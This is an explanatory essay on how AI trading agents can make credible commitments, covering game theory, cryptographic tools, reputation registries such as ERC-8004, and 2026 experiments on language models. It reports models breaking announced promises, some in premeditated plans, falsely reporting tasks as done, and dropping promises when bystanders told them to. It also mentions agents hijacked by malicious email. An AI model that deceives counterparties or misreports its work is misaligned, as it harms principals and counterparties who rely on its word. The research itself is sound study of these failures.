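# Commitments, contracts and verifiable claims between AI agents

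## What makes an agent's commitment credible?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying, booking or sending data, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents now buy goods, hire other agents and negotiate terms. The other party to the deal, the counterparty, may well be another agent with its own principal. Often the two agents have never dealt with each other, and neither can inspect the other to see what it will do.

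Most deals also involve a delay. One agent pays or hands over data today, and the other performs next week. People who trade with strangers have always had this problem, and they have dealt with it through courts, deposits, family ties and reputations. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) describes how ancient enemies exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass and married their children to each other. Software agents have no families, but they can make their commitments credible in a few ways that people cannot.

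### Promises, commitments, contracts and claims

A promise is a statement of what an agent will do, whether or not anything holds the agent to it. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), a paper on the formal study of promises, treats a promise as one-sided, expressing an intention but creating no obligation. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) adopt a scheme from earlier research on multi-agent systems in which a complete promise has six elements: who owes, to whom, what action, what triggers it, by when, and what would release the debtor. "I'll send you the part" specifies only the first three.

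A commitment is a promise backed by something that prevents the speaker from breaking it or leaves the speaker worse off for doing so. A promise is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the speaker to keep it. That reason is usually a commitment, but some promises are credible because keeping them is in the speaker's interest anyway.

A contract is a set of recorded terms that all parties accept and some mechanism or institution enforces. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* describes contracts as developing from many mutual promises, including promises about how each party will respond to a breach of trust.

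A claim is a statement that something is already true, such as which model is running or what a factory emits. Claims and commitments need different evidence. For example, an inspector can check today whether a part is in stock, but not whether it will ship next Friday.

### A trade that ought to happen

Suppose a buyer's agent needs a machine part worth 100 to its principal. A supplier's agent offers to make it for 70, payable in advance, and making it costs the supplier 50. If the supplier delivers, the buyer gains 30 and the supplier gains 20, for a joint surplus of 50. If the supplier takes the money and makes nothing, it gains 70 and the buyer loses 70.

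Once the payment has arrived, the supplier gains 20 if it delivers and 70 if it doesn't. The difference of 50 is the production cost it avoids by not delivering. The buyer's agent can work this out before it pays, so it refuses, and the surplus of 50 is lost even though both sides wanted the trade and neither misunderstood anything.

Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, builds a general account of markets around this difficulty. He argues that exchange is always sequential, because some time passes between giving something and getting something back, and that whoever performs last can renege. His model is a "game of trust" with the same structure as the trade above. The first player decides whether to start, and only the second can cheat.

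Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, illustrate the hold-up problem with a client who pays a builder for a house that will not be ready for over a year. Economists often use the term more narrowly. Che and Sákovics (2006), in *The Hold-up Problem*, apply it to cases where a trading partner can take part of the return on an investment made for that particular relationship. A supplier can face this narrower problem when payment is due on delivery. If the supplier spends 50 on a part that fits only one buyer's machine and the buyer's agent then offers 10, a supplier with no other customer does better to accept than to scrap the part. Paying on delivery instead of in advance therefore shifts the risk from the buyer to the supplier without removing it.

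The buyer can rationally pay without being certain of delivery. If it cares only about average returns and puts the chance of delivery at q, paying is worthwhile when 100q is at least 70, which means q must be at least 0.7. If nothing backs the supplier's promise and the supplier follows its own interest, q is zero.

### What talk can and cannot do

The supplier's agent could simply say that it will deliver. Economists call statements cheap talk when they cost nothing to make and bind nobody. It is tempting to conclude that such statements are worthless, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think this is a mistake. Two colleagues want to have dinner together and one says she is off to a certain restaurant. The other should believe her, because the message passes two tests:

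- She wants him to believe it only if it is true. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling.
- If he believes it, he will go there, and that gives her a reason to go there herself. This makes the message self-committing.

Much of what agents tell each other is credible because they have no reason to mislead each other. For example, two agents that need to agree on a file format or a delivery slot can do so just by talking.

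The supplier's promise fails both tests. The supplier wants the buyer to believe the promise whether or not it plans to deliver, and if the buyer believes it and pays, the supplier does better to keep the money and not deliver. Claims can fail in a similar way. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant wants the demanding, better-paid post whatever her real ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. A buyer likewise learns nothing when a supplier's agent describes its principal as reliable.

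Sometimes both sides can cheat at once, as when two agents swap datasets and each could send junk. The standard model for this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it looks like this, the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

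The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the customary names for the four payoffs: temptation (here 5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0). Defecting is better against a cooperator, 5 to 3, and also against a defector, 1 to 0. So two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A pledge to cooperate doesn't change these payoffs, so each player is still better off defecting after making one.

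Real people do not always play this way. Farrell and Rabin cite studies in which players with moderate stakes behaved as if they wanted to cooperate so long as the other did. Only experiments can show whether language models do anything similar.

### Making the promise worth keeping

What would make delivery the better choice for a supplier that cares only about its returns? Let p be the chance that someone catches and punishes a breach, and L what the punishment costs the supplier. Taking the money and not delivering is then worth 70 − pL on average. Delivering is worth 20. The supplier delivers if 20 is at least 70 − pL, which is to say if

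**pL ≥ 50.**

Self-interest alone gives an agent a reason to keep a promise when the gain from breaking it is at most p times L, where p is the probability of being caught and L is the resulting loss. If the gain is 50, the loss must be at least 62.5 when p is 0.8 and at least 500 when p is 0.1. This reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* starts from the observation that nobody takes obedience to law for granted.

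L can include anything the supplier would mind losing, such as damages, future custom or a deposit. If the only sanction is that a court makes it hand back the 70, then p has to be at least 50/70, or about 0.71. p is usually lower than it looks, because it is the product of the chances that someone notices the breach, proves it and collects. If each of those steps succeeds nine times in ten, p is about 0.73 and L has to be at least about 69.

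Raising L can make up for a low p, but a party can lose only what it has. A supplier whose reachable assets come to 40 cannot make this promise credible at any p, unless it has something else to lose. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) makes the same point about a contractor with no assets to pay damages. It concludes that the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations, gives a company the power to make promises. A company that others cannot sue has trouble borrowing or signing contracts.

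The other way to make a promise credible is to remove the option of breaking it. Schelling's essay is the classic account of why anyone would want fewer options. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer merely says he won't pay more, the seller has little reason to believe him. He can make the statement true by changing his own incentives. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see that.

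This works only if the seller can see the bet and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling notes that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A supplier's deposit has the same weakness if its holder can be persuaded to return it. The buyer in this example also used his commitment to pressure the seller, and a device that backs a promise to deliver can back a threat just as well.

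### What the buyer's agent has to check

The condition pL ≥ 50 assumes, first, that someone bears the loss. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities and proposes "identity binding", which means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, as long as someone can obtain it when things go wrong. If nobody can trace the supplier's agent to a principal, and the agent has no deposit or reputation of its own to lose, L is zero regardless of the terms.

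The agent must also be able to do what it promises. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, though in the terms used above it is only a promise. They sent 293 requests of this kind to several models. When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising the impossible or by reporting a job as done when it was not. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol, which also judged its own answers, failed in 4.4%. Its rate was lower mostly because it deferred or asked a question instead. Even when it had a suitable tool, it sometimes made the promise without calling the tool.

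These were promises to users, and more than half of the requests came from hand-written templates, so the rates do not carry over directly to trading agents. But trading agents can make the same type of error. If a supplier's agent says the factory will ship a part on Friday but has no way to place an order there, its promise is empty, and a penalty will not give it the means to deliver.

A credible commitment also requires a reason to perform or a mechanism that compels performance. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, argue that a legal duty alone would not give an AI agent a reason to care about breaching it, and that text in general cannot make an agent comply. This seems right about the agent, but it matters less where a solvent principal answers for the agent, because the principal does care about the consequences of a breach, and it chooses, instructs and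 supervises the agent. Mistakes and hijacking are harder cases. An agent that has read a malicious email may break a promise that its principal had good reason to keep. Only a mechanism that blocks the breach will help in those cases, such as an escrow that holds the money until the goods arrive.

Finally, someone has to be able to observe performance. In Schelling's example, a briber cannot see how a bribed voter votes in a secret ballot, and may have to pay on the election result instead. Similarly, a buyer can easily see that a box has arrived but may not be able to tell whether the steel inside meets the specification. Suppose the supplier can save 30 by making an inferior part for 20 instead of 50, and the buyer would find out and obtain a penalty only one time in ten. L then has to be 300 to deter cheating, far more than it took to deter outright theft at p = 0.8. The terms may have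 to refer to something measurable, such as a test result, even though the buyer wants a part that lasts.

### Copies, new names and updates

Most of this would hold for two human traders. Agents differ because their operators can copy, rename and update them, and because outsiders can sometimes inspect them.

Chan and colleagues distinguish a model from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own history, memory, tools and user. Instances of the same model can behave differently, so a good experience with one is imperfect evidence about the next. A single operator can also run many instances under invented identities and have them vouch for each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Wyse and colleagues treat the bare promises of AI agents as cheap talk, because operators can start and end agents at will and the agents may never acquire a stable reputation. This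 argument is convincing for anonymous agents, but much less so when a promise can be traced to a firm, because the firm outlasts any instance it runs.

Renaming limits L. If an operator can replace both a disgraced name and its track record for 5, it loses at most 5 when the name is ruined, compared with the 50 it gains by cheating.

Evidence about an agent's behaviour can become outdated overnight if the operator changes the model or its instructions. Chan and colleagues warn that certified statements about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated the longer it operates. Building the promised behaviour into the model itself is not enough either, since the user can shut the agent down.

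An agent can in principle be inspected, whereas a human trader has no way to show that he means to deliver. The agent's operator could publish the program that does the trading, or use special hardware to show which program is running. A counterparty could rely on that evidence even if the agent had no track record.

### Hashes, signatures and cryptographic commitments

Three basic tools from cryptography help to fix what an agent has said.

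A hash function is a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Designers build hash functions so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, or recover an unpredictable input from its hash. Two agents can therefore compare hashes to check that they hold the same forty-page specification.

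A digital signature is data showing that the holder of a secret key approved an exact message. The signer computes it from the message and the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a price in the message from 70 to 90, the check fails. A signature does not show who holds the key, whether the holder had authority to agree, or whether the message is true.

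A cryptographic commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data so that its author can reveal them later and others can check them. A simple way to make one is to hash the data together with a long random number. Suppose two suppliers' agents submit sealed bids. Each sends its hash first. When both hashes are in, each reveals its price and random number, and everyone recomputes the hashes. Neither agent can change its bid after seeing the other's. Without the random number, a rival could hash every plausible price and look for a match.

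Cryptographic commitments and signatures both fix what an agent said, but a cryptographic commitment, despite its name, does not oblige anyone to deliver anything. In the buyer's trade, they raise p because signed terms let the buyer prove to a third party exactly what the supplier promised, but the loss L has to come from something else.

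## Do language-model agents keep promises that nothing enforces?

Suppose the buyer has paid the 70, and nobody will punish the supplier's agent if it delivers nothing. An agent that only maximizes its returns keeps the money. But many agents run on large language models, which are trained on human writing and then trained further to be helpful. Such an agent might deliver just because it said it would. Several experiments in 2026 tested this, mostly by putting models into small games and comparing what they announced with what they did.

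An agent that fails to do what it said may be unwilling, unable or unaware. An unwilling agent could keep its promise but gains more by breaking it. An unable agent's tools and set-up give it no way to carry out the promised action. If an agent is unaware, the promise plays no part in its decision when the time comes to act. The cause matters because a penalty can deter only an unwilling agent.

### Assigned promises in one-shot games

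Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six standard games:

- **Diner's Dilemma:** diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish.
- **Public Goods:** players put tokens into a pot, which grows by half, and everyone gets an equal share of it.
- **Tragedy of the Commons:** fishers each catch 0 to 5 fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three per fisher.
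- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** someone has to bear a small cost, or everyone suffers a large loss.
- **El Farol Bar:** going out is fun only if fewer than half the group goes.
- **Weakest Link:** the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward, and effort is costly.

The prompt gave each model the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made, and the other players' announcements. The model then chose its real action in private. The researchers worked through the possible announcements for groups of three, four and five, asked each model five times per scenario, and took its most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

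Some of these promises were better broken. Suppose three fishers share a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish. One has announced 2 and the others 4 each, which makes 10, so if all three keep their word they all get nothing. If the first fisher catches 1 instead, the lake survives and everyone keeps their catch. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted deviations by their effect on the deviating player and on the group, assuming that the others do as they announced:

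| Deviation | Player's own payoff | Group outcome | Rate when the chance existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

A supplier that takes the money and makes nothing belongs in the selfish row. Taken at face value, a breach rate of 38.4% would mean delivery 61.6% of the time, but paying in advance is worthwhile for the buyer only if that figure is at least 70%. The breach rate is an average, though, and models differ widely. In Public Goods, where every profitable deviation harms the group, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B took nearly every such chance with three players, while Qwen3-30B took none.

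The 56.6% figure can be compared with the rate for a program that ignores its own announcement and picks the action with the highest payoff given what the others announced. In Public Goods the best contribution is always 0, and the assigned announcements are spread evenly from 0 to 5, so this program departs from its announcement five times in six. In the games with only two actions it does so half the time. Its average over all six games is about two-thirds, and GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%. Most of the other models had lower rates, either because the announcement influenced their choice or because they failed to spot the better action.

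The prompts pushed the models towards this behaviour. The rules set their goal as maximising their payout, and the prompt contained no instruction to keep their word. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a paper on negotiation between language models, argues that the tension between being a helpful assistant and being a competitive player makes models especially sensitive to prompts. Adding one sentence about honouring announcements might have lowered the rates considerably. But a principal who sends an agent to trade may well tell it to get the best deal it can, and the counterparty will not see those instructions.

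The researchers also assigned the promises, so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model which breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but this doesn't follow, because a model that chooses its own promises might make only those it intends to keep.

### Did the models notice?

The researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and score how far each showed awareness of the breach. About half (49.6%) of the reasoning samples did not mention the announcement. Another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging that the agent had departed from it. About 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms such as "reconsidering", and the remaining 16% either described it as something like lying or reasoned about it strategically.

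Two of the published examples come from the fishing game. GPT-5-nano announced 1 fish and caught 5, and in its explanation it only worked out how many it could take without collapsing the lake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced 0 and also caught 5, but it wrote that the rules had no mechanism for enforcing announcements. GPT-5-nano seems to have been unaware that it was breaking a promise, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been unwilling to keep one.

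Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking occurs without verbalised awareness and looks more like unreflective payoff-seeking than deliberate deception. The strength of this result depends on how one counts the neutral explanations. If they count as awareness, 54% of the breaches are classed as unaware, and the share exceeds half in only four of the nine models. The evidence is also indirect. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", some companies filter the reasoning their models show, and a short explanation can omit something that influenced the choice.

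### Self-chosen promises over ten rounds

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), dealt with the problem of assigned announcements. It put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into groups of five, which played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action in private. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated the others' trustworthiness, and these ratings went into its next plan. The experiment covered about 126,000 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round).

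In groups made up of a single model, the agents broke their own announcements at these rates:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

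Letting the models choose their own promises did not make them reliable, but the results depended a lot on the game. Claude's perfect score came in Weakest Link, where a player who expects everyone else to make full effort does best by making full effort too. An announcement of full effort is therefore self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense, and the Claude groups earned the maximum in every round. Incentives do not explain everything, because GPT-5.2 and Llama did much worse in the same game.

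Breach rates often fell over the rounds, but this did not always mean that the agents had started to cooperate. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, yet its payoff stayed close to 5, the amount each player gets when nobody contributes. It had mostly switched to announcing truthfully that it would free-ride. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%, and its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 out of a possible 7.50, so the Claude agents did contribute more.

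In about four-fifths of the breaches in single-model groups, the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement, and the agent then followed the plan. The researchers call this premeditation, but they caution that the plan is also model-generated text and may not reflect what drives the model's choice. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent intended to do and what it would say in public, which may have suggested to the agent that the two could differ.

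This may also explain why one study found that agents were mostly unaware of breaking their promises, while the other found that they mostly planned to. The planning step in the ten-round games prompted the models to think about their announcements, and nothing in the one-shot games did. Whether a breach looks unaware or deliberate depends partly on what the agent is prompted to write down.

### The Diner's Dilemma in numbers

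A cheap dish gives a diner enjoyment worth 5 and adds 2 to the bill. An expensive dish gives 10 and adds 8. If k of the five diners order the expensive dish, the bill comes to 10 + 6k and each diner pays 2 + 1.2k. The payoffs are then

**cheap: 3 − 1.2k, expensive: 8 − 1.2k.**

| Expensive orders (k) | Payoff from cheap | Payoff from expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 3.2 |
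| 5 | – | 2.0 |

A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 in enjoyment and pays 1.2 more, for a net gain of 3.8 whatever the others do. Each of the other four loses 1.2. If everyone follows this reasoning, each gets 2 instead of the 3 they could all have had.

The five GPT-5.2 agents announced that they would order the cheap option, then ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. The five Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced the expensive option, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. A counterparty therefore can't tell from the breach rate alone whether the breaches hurt anyone.

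In mixed groups they did. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, while the others earned 2.62 each. The payoff formulas give these results if the majority always ordered the expensive option and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Llama earned even less when it announced last and could see all four other announcements, getting 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude.

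Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the models reading announcements in incompatible ways: Llama behaved as if announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. Some of their results fit this explanation badly. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llamas earned 4.38 each, against about 1.53 for each GPT-5.2 agent. And with one Llama among four Claudes, Llama's orders matched the Claudes' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claudes' orders matched Llama's 80% of the time. One would expect the reverse if Llama were the trusting party. The results clearly show losses in one-Llama groups but leave the cause uncertain. A buyer wanting to know how its agent will fare against another company's model would have to test the two together.

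All these payoffs were numbers in a prompt, and nobody lost money. The researchers warn against citing the rates as estimates for deployed systems.

### Where talk without enforcement helped

Other experiments are more encouraging. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against either GPT-5.2 or another person. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, but here it opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten, followed the rule it stated, and rarely defected first. A single chat before the game raised the human players' rate of cooperation with the model from 49% to 84%.

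The incentives in this game were different, however. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. The payoff per round was 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 37 for defecting against a cooperator. If a player who has been cheated defects from then on, continued cooperation is worth 30/0.2 = 150 on average, while cheating immediately is worth 37 + 0.8 × 17/0.2 = 105. Keeping the promise was therefore in GPT-5.2's interest as long as its partner might retaliate. A diner at a table of five has no such protection, because ordering an expensive meal in revenge also hurts the people who kept their word. The result is good evidence that a model can honour an agreement when the other side can retaliate, but weaker evidence about promises that nothing enforces.

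Non-binding messages also helped in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), which paired up four small models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, for ten-round games. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma to one in which the players' interests agree. Without messages, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When each agent could send one sentence before acting, this fell to 18.9%, and cooperation and payoffs rose.

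But Lorè and colleagues measured how often an agent repeated its own last action, not whether it did what it had said it would do, so an agent that defects in every round counts as perfectly stable. The baseline was also strange, because without messages Qwen 2.5 7B switched between the two actions at every opportunity in 91.5% of its runs. Part of the benefit of messages may have come from breaking this pattern.

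*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes agents that could attack each other or hold back. Agents publicly pledged restraint and kept the peace, then cited the peaceful rounds as evidence that the pledges were credible. By then they were relying on past behaviour as well as on the pledges.

### Promises that could never be kept

The models in these games could have kept their promises by choosing the action they had announced. Tang and colleagues studied empty commitments, which were impossible to keep from the start. Their feasibility test checks whether the agent has any way to carry out the promised action once its trigger occurs and before its deadline. That depends on the agent's tools and on whether it can act after its current reply, schedule itself to run again, remember past conversations, and give tasks to other people.

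- **Capability:** no tool performs the action, as when an agent without email says "I'll email you the summary".
- **Temporal:** the agent will not be running at the right time and cannot schedule itself, as with "I'll remind you tomorrow".
- **Agentive:** somebody else has to act and the agent cannot assign them the task, as with "A colleague will call you back".

The supplier's promise to ship on Friday could fail on all three counts: the agent may have no access to the order system, nothing may restart it on Friday, and the warehouse staff may not take instructions from it. Anyone who knows the agent's set-up can check this as soon as it makes the promise, without guessing at its motives. In the study, one model picked out the promises in each reply without seeing the agent's tools. Fixed rules then compared the promises with the set-up, and a model judged only the unclear cases.

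A feasible promise still goes unkept if the agent never calls the tool it needs. The 45.9% failure rate among small models without tools consists of empty commitments (37.2% of replies) and false reports that a job was done (8.7%). A false "order placed" may be worse for a buyer than an empty promise, because the buyer will stop looking for another supplier. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false reports in 5,860 replies.

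The automatic checker tended to flag too many replies. Two people labelled a sample by hand, and even if none of the false alarms they found are counted as failures, the small models' failure rate is still at least 31.5%.

Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes on the small models. The simplest was to add a few sentences to the prompt stating what the agent could and could not do after its reply. A stricter version also told it to call the right tool or say plainly that it couldn't help. In the third, the checker read every reply and the model rewrote any that failed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, where an over-refusal means turning down a request that the agent could have met:

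| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The two prompt changes take almost no extra compute. Stating the facts helped only when the agent had no tools, and the stricter instructions made agents refuse reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting worked best, but it takes an extra pass over every reply and a second draft of about 29% of them. It also doesn't change the tool calls, so the rewritten reply is more honest but the reminder still isn't set. That honesty is still useful in a trade, because a supplier's agent that admits it cannot place the order saves the buyer from paying 70 for nothing.

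GPT-6.1 Sol is newer than the models in the two promise-breaking studies, and its 4.4% failure rate suggests that better models make fewer impossible promises. This rate does not show that they are more willing to keep a promise when they would benefit from breaking it.

### Promises that someone else cancels

An agent that is able and willing to keep its promises can still misjudge whether a promise binds it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. Only the person to whom an agent made a promise should be able to release the agent from it, regardless of anyone else's rank. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before they answer, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models also resumed a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to.

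In the buyer's trade, someone with no authority could tell the supplier's agent that the buyer no longer needs the part, and the agent might cancel the order after taking the money. A penalty would not prevent this, because the agent would think it was doing what the buyer wanted. Telling the models who may release a promise corrected their deference to the wrong people. To correct their mistaken changes to a promise's status, they also had to be told which promises were still open, and an agent could keep that list itself. The workplace was synthetic and most of its replies were scripted, so the size of the problem in real trade is unknown, but keeping a list of open promises takes little effort.

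## When is a good track record enough?

If the buyer's agent will need more parts later, a supplier's agent that takes the 70 and delivers nothing gains 50 but loses those later orders. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, distinguish two ways the future can keep people honest. Repetition gives people a reason to treat a partner well if they expect to meet again. Reputation spreads news of their behaviour, so they have a reason to treat strangers well too. Either way, the supplier stands to lose future profits, which can provide the loss L that a bare promise lacks.

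### How much future trade does it take?

The answer depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1. It is the weight the supplier gives to profit in the next round compared with the same profit now, and it is lower if another order is unlikely or the supplier is impatient. A supplier that always delivers earns 20 a round, which is worth

**20 + 20d + 20d² + … = 20/(1 − d).**

If buyers permanently refuse to deal with a supplier after it defaults, defaulting earns it 70 once and nothing afterwards. Delivering every order is worth 20/(1 − d), so the supplier prefers to deliver when d is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. If d reflects only the chance of another order, the supplier expects 1/(1 − d) orders in total. At the threshold, that is 3.5 orders, which together earn the same 70 as defaulting.

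At d = 0.9 the supplier expects ten orders. Future orders are worth 180, far more than the 50 it would gain by defaulting. Language models can respond to this kind of incentive, as GPT-5.2 did in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated game.

The calculation assumes that buyers always discover a default. If they discover it with probability p, the condition at d = 0.9 becomes 180p ≥ 50, so p must be at least 0.28. This is easy to meet when a box fails to arrive, but harder with the inferior steel, which the buyer rarely detects. Future trade must then be worth 300, which requires d = 15/16, or sixteen expected orders.

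For a track record to be enough, the agents must also not know which order will be their last. If both know that the tenth order is the last, the supplier has no reason to deliver it, so the buyer won't pay for it. The supplier then has no future sale to lose by failing to deliver the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier order, back to the first. An operator that plans to retire its agent next month may know that the last order is coming when its customers don't.

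Large orders are a further risk. Defaulting on an order k times the usual size gains the supplier 50 × k, so at d = 0.9 even a supplier with a perfect record does better by cheating when k exceeds 3.6. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as a form of capital that an agent can either preserve or cash in. A better score, or a longer record behind the same score, attracts more business, which increases both the income the agent would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal. A buyer's agent should therefore compare the order it is about to place with the orders on which the supplier earned its record.

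### When the supplier can change its name

This assumes that a bad record follows the supplier. Suppose instead that the supplier can drop its name and buy a new one for c in the next round, and that buyers trust newcomers at once. Defaulting gains the supplier 50 now and costs it only c next round, which is worth dc today. To deter default, c must be at least 50/d, or about 56 when d is 0.9. Patience no longer prevents default, because even a supplier with d close to 1 will default if a new name costs less than 50.

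Friedman and Resnick examined what happens when people can freely change their names. In their model, players meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone can see the full history of every name, and nobody knows when they will leave. If names are fixed, players can keep cooperating indefinitely by cooperating with newcomers and well-behaved veterans and punishing anyone who has just misbehaved. This fails if players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer.

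In theory, a harsher rule would restore cooperation by having everybody defect for ever after a single defection by anyone. But then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for all. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes or a little malice, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with poor treatment from established players. Changing the rules of behaviour therefore cannot remove the distrust of newcomers that arises when names are easy to replace.

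### Fake, bought and outdated reviews

An operator can also mount a Sybil attack, in which it invents many agents that vouch for each other. The buyer's agent then sees a long record of trades that never took place.

Real customers can also mislead. Friedman and Resnick mention an online buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative comment. They also note that eBay's founder had to urge users to give negative feedback when it was deserved, apparently because users feared getting negative feedback in return. A record without complaints can therefore make the service look better than it was.

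Even an honest record may be out of date, because an agent can keep its name and ratings when its model, instructions or owner changes. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a new model changes an agent's behaviour. The tester swaps the model, keeps everything else fixed, and has an independent model score the behaviour before and after. Only a difference larger than the ordinary variation between runs of the same model counts as drift. A new model can perform better and still behave differently, so a good benchmark result does not show that old reviews still apply.

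An agent can also change by accident. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes experiments in which agents that lost the part of the prompt anchoring their assigned persona went back to the model's default identity, sometimes with no visible change in behaviour. The study covered only one model family and one software set-up, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

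Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent's identity should include its operator and its model or software version as well as its past behaviour. Buyers could then give less weight to reviews of earlier versions. But an honest agent would also lose some of the benefit of its good reviews with every update.

### A public registry for agents

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for giving agents public identities and track records on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain, and on Ethereum anyone can add entries for a fee. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard in August 2025, and it went live in January 2026. Developers have since deployed it on other networks, including Base and BNB Smart Chain. The design has three registries:

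- **Identity:** each agent gets a number and a token that its owner can sell. The token points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it.
- **Reputation:** any account can rate any agent by posting a number, with optional tags for what the number measures. It can also link to a file containing proof of payment. The software stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but nobody else.
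- **Validation:** an agent can ask a named validator to check a piece of its work, for example by redoing it, and the registry records the verdict.

An early draft published by Ethereum required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer, and still warned that fake identities could inflate an agent's reputation. The version now running has no such requirement and no official overall score. Anyone consulting the registry decides which reviewers and tags to count, and the designers expected independent services to emerge to assess the reviewers.

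Singh's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026) reports that the developers withdrew the validation registry to rework it, and that in September 2026 the official deployment still lacked it. For now, a buyer's agent can look up only names and ratings. Singh also notes that when an owner sells an identity, its reputation goes with it. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis showing that the chance to sell a name privately gives an owner who is about to leave a reason to protect its reputation. But the buyer may plan to use that reputation to cheat people.

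### What researchers found in the registries

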